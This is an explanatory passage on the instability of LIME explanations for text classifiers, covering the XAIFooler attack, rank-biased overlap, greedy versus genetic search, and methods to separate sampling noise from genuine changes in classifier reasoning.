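ExpGA depends on explanations that may be unreliable. One way to test an explanation method is to make a small edit that should hardly matter and see whether the explanation changes.

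Most work of this kind on text has tested LIME. LIME makes thousands of copies of a text with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then trains a simple model, such as a logistic regression, to predict the classifier's output from which words remain. The explanation lists the words in order of influence, as measured by their weights in the simple model.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, built a search called XAIFooler to change LIME's list. It looks for the edited text x' that minimises

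similarity(explanation of x, explanation of x')

under four conditions:

- The classifier's label stays the same.
- The two texts are similar enough in meaning.
- The number of replaced words stays below a limit.
- The most influential words in the original explanation also appear in the new one.

Without the last condition, a search could change the explanation just by editing the top words, because replacing a word removes it from the list.

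XAIFooler is a greedy search built on TextAttack. It does not change the most influential words, and it ranks the rest by the effect of deleting each one. At each position, it tries nearby words from an embedding table and keeps a replacement if it makes the explanation less similar to the original one. Every candidate needs its own LIME explanation, which takes 1,500 to 4,500 queries, so testing 100 candidates on a long review takes 450,000 queries.

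To compare two lists, Burger and colleagues use rank-biased overlap, or RBO, which gives more weight to words near the top:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · A_d

A_d is the share of the top d words that the two lists have in common, and the sum runs over every depth d. The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top places.

Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, give an example in which someone wishes their dog were more helpful when they play tennis. Changing "play" to "toy" moved "tennis" from seventh place to first. With p = 0.5, the first four depths give:

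| Depth | Original word | Word after the edit | Overlap A_d | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dogs | tennis | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | balls | dogs | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | helpful | balls | 2/3 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 4 | fetching | love | 2/4 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |

The remaining depths add about 0.05, for a similarity of 28.9%. The score is low even though the lists share seven of their eight words, because the first place alone carries half the weight.

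RBO also treats a synonym as a different word. In an example from *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024), "vomit" is third in the original list and "puked" is third in the new one. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) reports a similarity of 0.75 for what appears to be the same example. Treating the two words as the same would raise it to about 0.82.

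Burger and colleagues tested XAIFooler on film reviews, descriptions of medical symptoms and short texts from a gender-bias dataset. In one symptom description, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved the word "joint" (in "joint pain") from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking without changing the predicted illness.

The table shows the average share of top words that stayed at the top, for DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. The "no edit" column compares LIME explanations of the same text, which can differ because LIME deletes words at random.

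| Texts | Top words counted | No edit | Random edits | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Symptoms | 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Gender-bias texts | 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

XAIFooler's edits clearly changed the explanations by more than LIME's usual variation. On average, 27% of the top words dropped out after the edits, but 15% dropped out without any edit, so sampling noise may account for more than half of the turnover. XAIFooler's effect was larger on a measure of how far the top words moved, at more than twice the change without edits. On the gender-bias texts, random edits displaced nearly as many top words as XAIFooler's did, but preserved the meaning less well.

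Ranking the words helped this search too. When XAIFooler edited words in random order but still chose the best replacements, 79% of the top words stayed in place, compared with 73% for the full method.

### A slower search finds more instability

XAIFooler measures how much an explanation changes within a limit on the number of edits. Burger and Walter instead ask how few edits it takes to lower the explanation's similarity to the original to a set threshold. In the tennis example, four edits lowered the similarity to 26.5%, only slightly below the 28.9% reached by changing "play" to "toy" alone.

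They compared XAIFooler's greedy search with a genetic algorithm that kept a population of 10 texts for up to 10 generations. The genetic algorithm took about 3.5 times as long per example. They used about 20 texts from each of two datasets, with nine similarity measures and four thresholds. The table shows some of the results for the descriptions of symptoms.

| Similarity measure | 30% or lower: greedy | 30% or lower: genetic | 50% or lower: greedy | 50% or lower: genetic |
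|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 9% | 45% | 22% | 50% |
| Spearman, weighted | 4% | 35% | 61% | 80% |
| Jaccard | 9% | 5% | 100% | 95% |
| Jaccard, weighted | 0% | 0% | 4% | 30% |
| Kendall | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Jaccard counts shared words and ignores their order, Kendall counts pairs of words whose order differs, and Spearman adds up how far the words move. The weighted versions also use LIME's weights.

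The genetic algorithm succeeded more often in 40 of the 72 comparisons across both datasets and less often in 14, with 18 ties. Many of the differences amount to one or two texts. The published percentages look like fractions of different totals, such as 17 texts for one search and 20 for the other, so the two searches may not have covered exactly the same texts.

The evidence for smaller edits is weaker. The smallest successful edit was the same size for both searches in most comparisons. With weighted Spearman at the 30% threshold, however, it was three words for the genetic algorithm and seven for greedy search. Burger and Walter also didn't give greedy search the extra time, for example by widening it into a beam search. The gains may therefore come from testing more candidates rather than from crossover or keeping a population.

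Still, the results show that a weak search can make an explanation method look much more stable than it is. With RBO at the 30% threshold, greedy search found instability in about one explanation in eleven, while the genetic algorithm found it in nearly half. As with robustness, a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful edit exists. The choice of measure matters at least as much as the strength of the search, since every explanation was unstable by Kendall's measure and almost none were by weighted Jaccard.

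Some of the edits also changed the meaning. Greedy search changed "knees" to "hips" in a description of a rash, and the edit met all the automatic constraints. The genetic algorithm changed "having headaches" to "adopting headaches". An explanation that changes after such an edit isn't necessarily unstable.

### What an unstable explanation shows

Even if an edit preserves the meaning, the explanation might change for three reasons. LIME may have deleted different words by chance, it may describe the classifier badly, or the classifier may have reached the same label in a different way.

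An unstable explanation is easily confused with a change in the classifier's reasons. Burger and colleagues mainly conclude that LIME is unstable, but after a test on hate-speech detection they also conclude that their edits can make a classifier give correct predictions "for wrong reasons". The second conclusion assumes that LIME accurately describes how the classifier handled the edited text. A change in LIME's list of important words can't show on its own which conclusion is right.

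In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed that the information a classifier uses can change while its label stays the same. They built a model whose first part selects some of the words and whose second part receives only those words and predicts the label. The selected words therefore show what information the model used for its decision, without the need for an explanation method.

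Ju and colleagues then adapted TextFooler to change which words the model selects without changing the label. On SST-2, where the model selects about 20% of the words, editing 10% of a text's words made the selections before and after the edit completely different in 31.8% of cases. Editing 20% raised this to 50.5%. They counted synonyms as the same word, so the replacements themselves don't explain the difference.

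A faithful explanation of this model would have to change after these edits. The result may not apply equally to ordinary classifiers, which can use all the words at once and may change their reasoning more gradually. It still shows that keeping the label fixed is a weak control, because with two possible labels, even a classifier that chose at random would keep the same label half the time.

Sampling noise is the easiest of the three causes to check. Burger and colleagues measured it by changing the number of copies LIME makes. Explanations from 1,000 to 7,000 copies were on average 84% similar to those from the default 5,000 for the symptoms, and 71.5% similar for the longer film reviews. An edit's effect should be clearly larger than this variation, and LIME should use enough copies to keep the variation small.

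A search also needs a stricter check than a single edit does, because it picks the most extreme of many noisy results. Suppose 1% of repeated explanations fall below the threshold by chance. A search that compares 300 explanations has a 95% chance of finding at least one below the threshold, even if none of its edits has an effect. Explaining the final text several more times, with new random deletions, would show whether the change persists.

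Separating a fault in LIME from a real change in the classifier is harder. Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanation methods on classifiers that have been made more robust, and leaving out low-confidence predictions, because the reasoning behind the remaining predictions should be more stable. Another option is to test LIME on a classifier simple enough to understand directly. If the classifier adds up a fixed score for each word, replacing "gets" with "becomes" can't change the contribution of "joint pain", so a large, lasting change in LIME's weight for those words would be an error in LIME.

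For an ordinary classifier, deleting the disputed words from both texts can show whether the classifier depends on them less after the edit. Suppose deleting "joint pain" lowers the predicted illness's probability from 0.90 to 0.50 in the original and from 0.88 to 0.49 in the edited text. The words matter about as much as before, so the drop of "joint" to eleventh place in LIME's ranking is probably an error. If the probability in the edited text falls only to 0.85, the classifier does depend less on those words.

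This check takes only four queries, but it is biased, because measuring the effect of a deletion is itself an explanation method. Ju and colleagues compared three explanation methods by editing the words each ranked highest and measuring how much the output changed. The method based on deletion did best when they deleted the words, and a method based on replacing words with BERT's suggestions did best when they made such replacements. The third method came last in both tests but first when they blanked out the least important words, which is close to how that method works. Replacing "joint pain" with another symptom could therefore give a different answer from deleting it.
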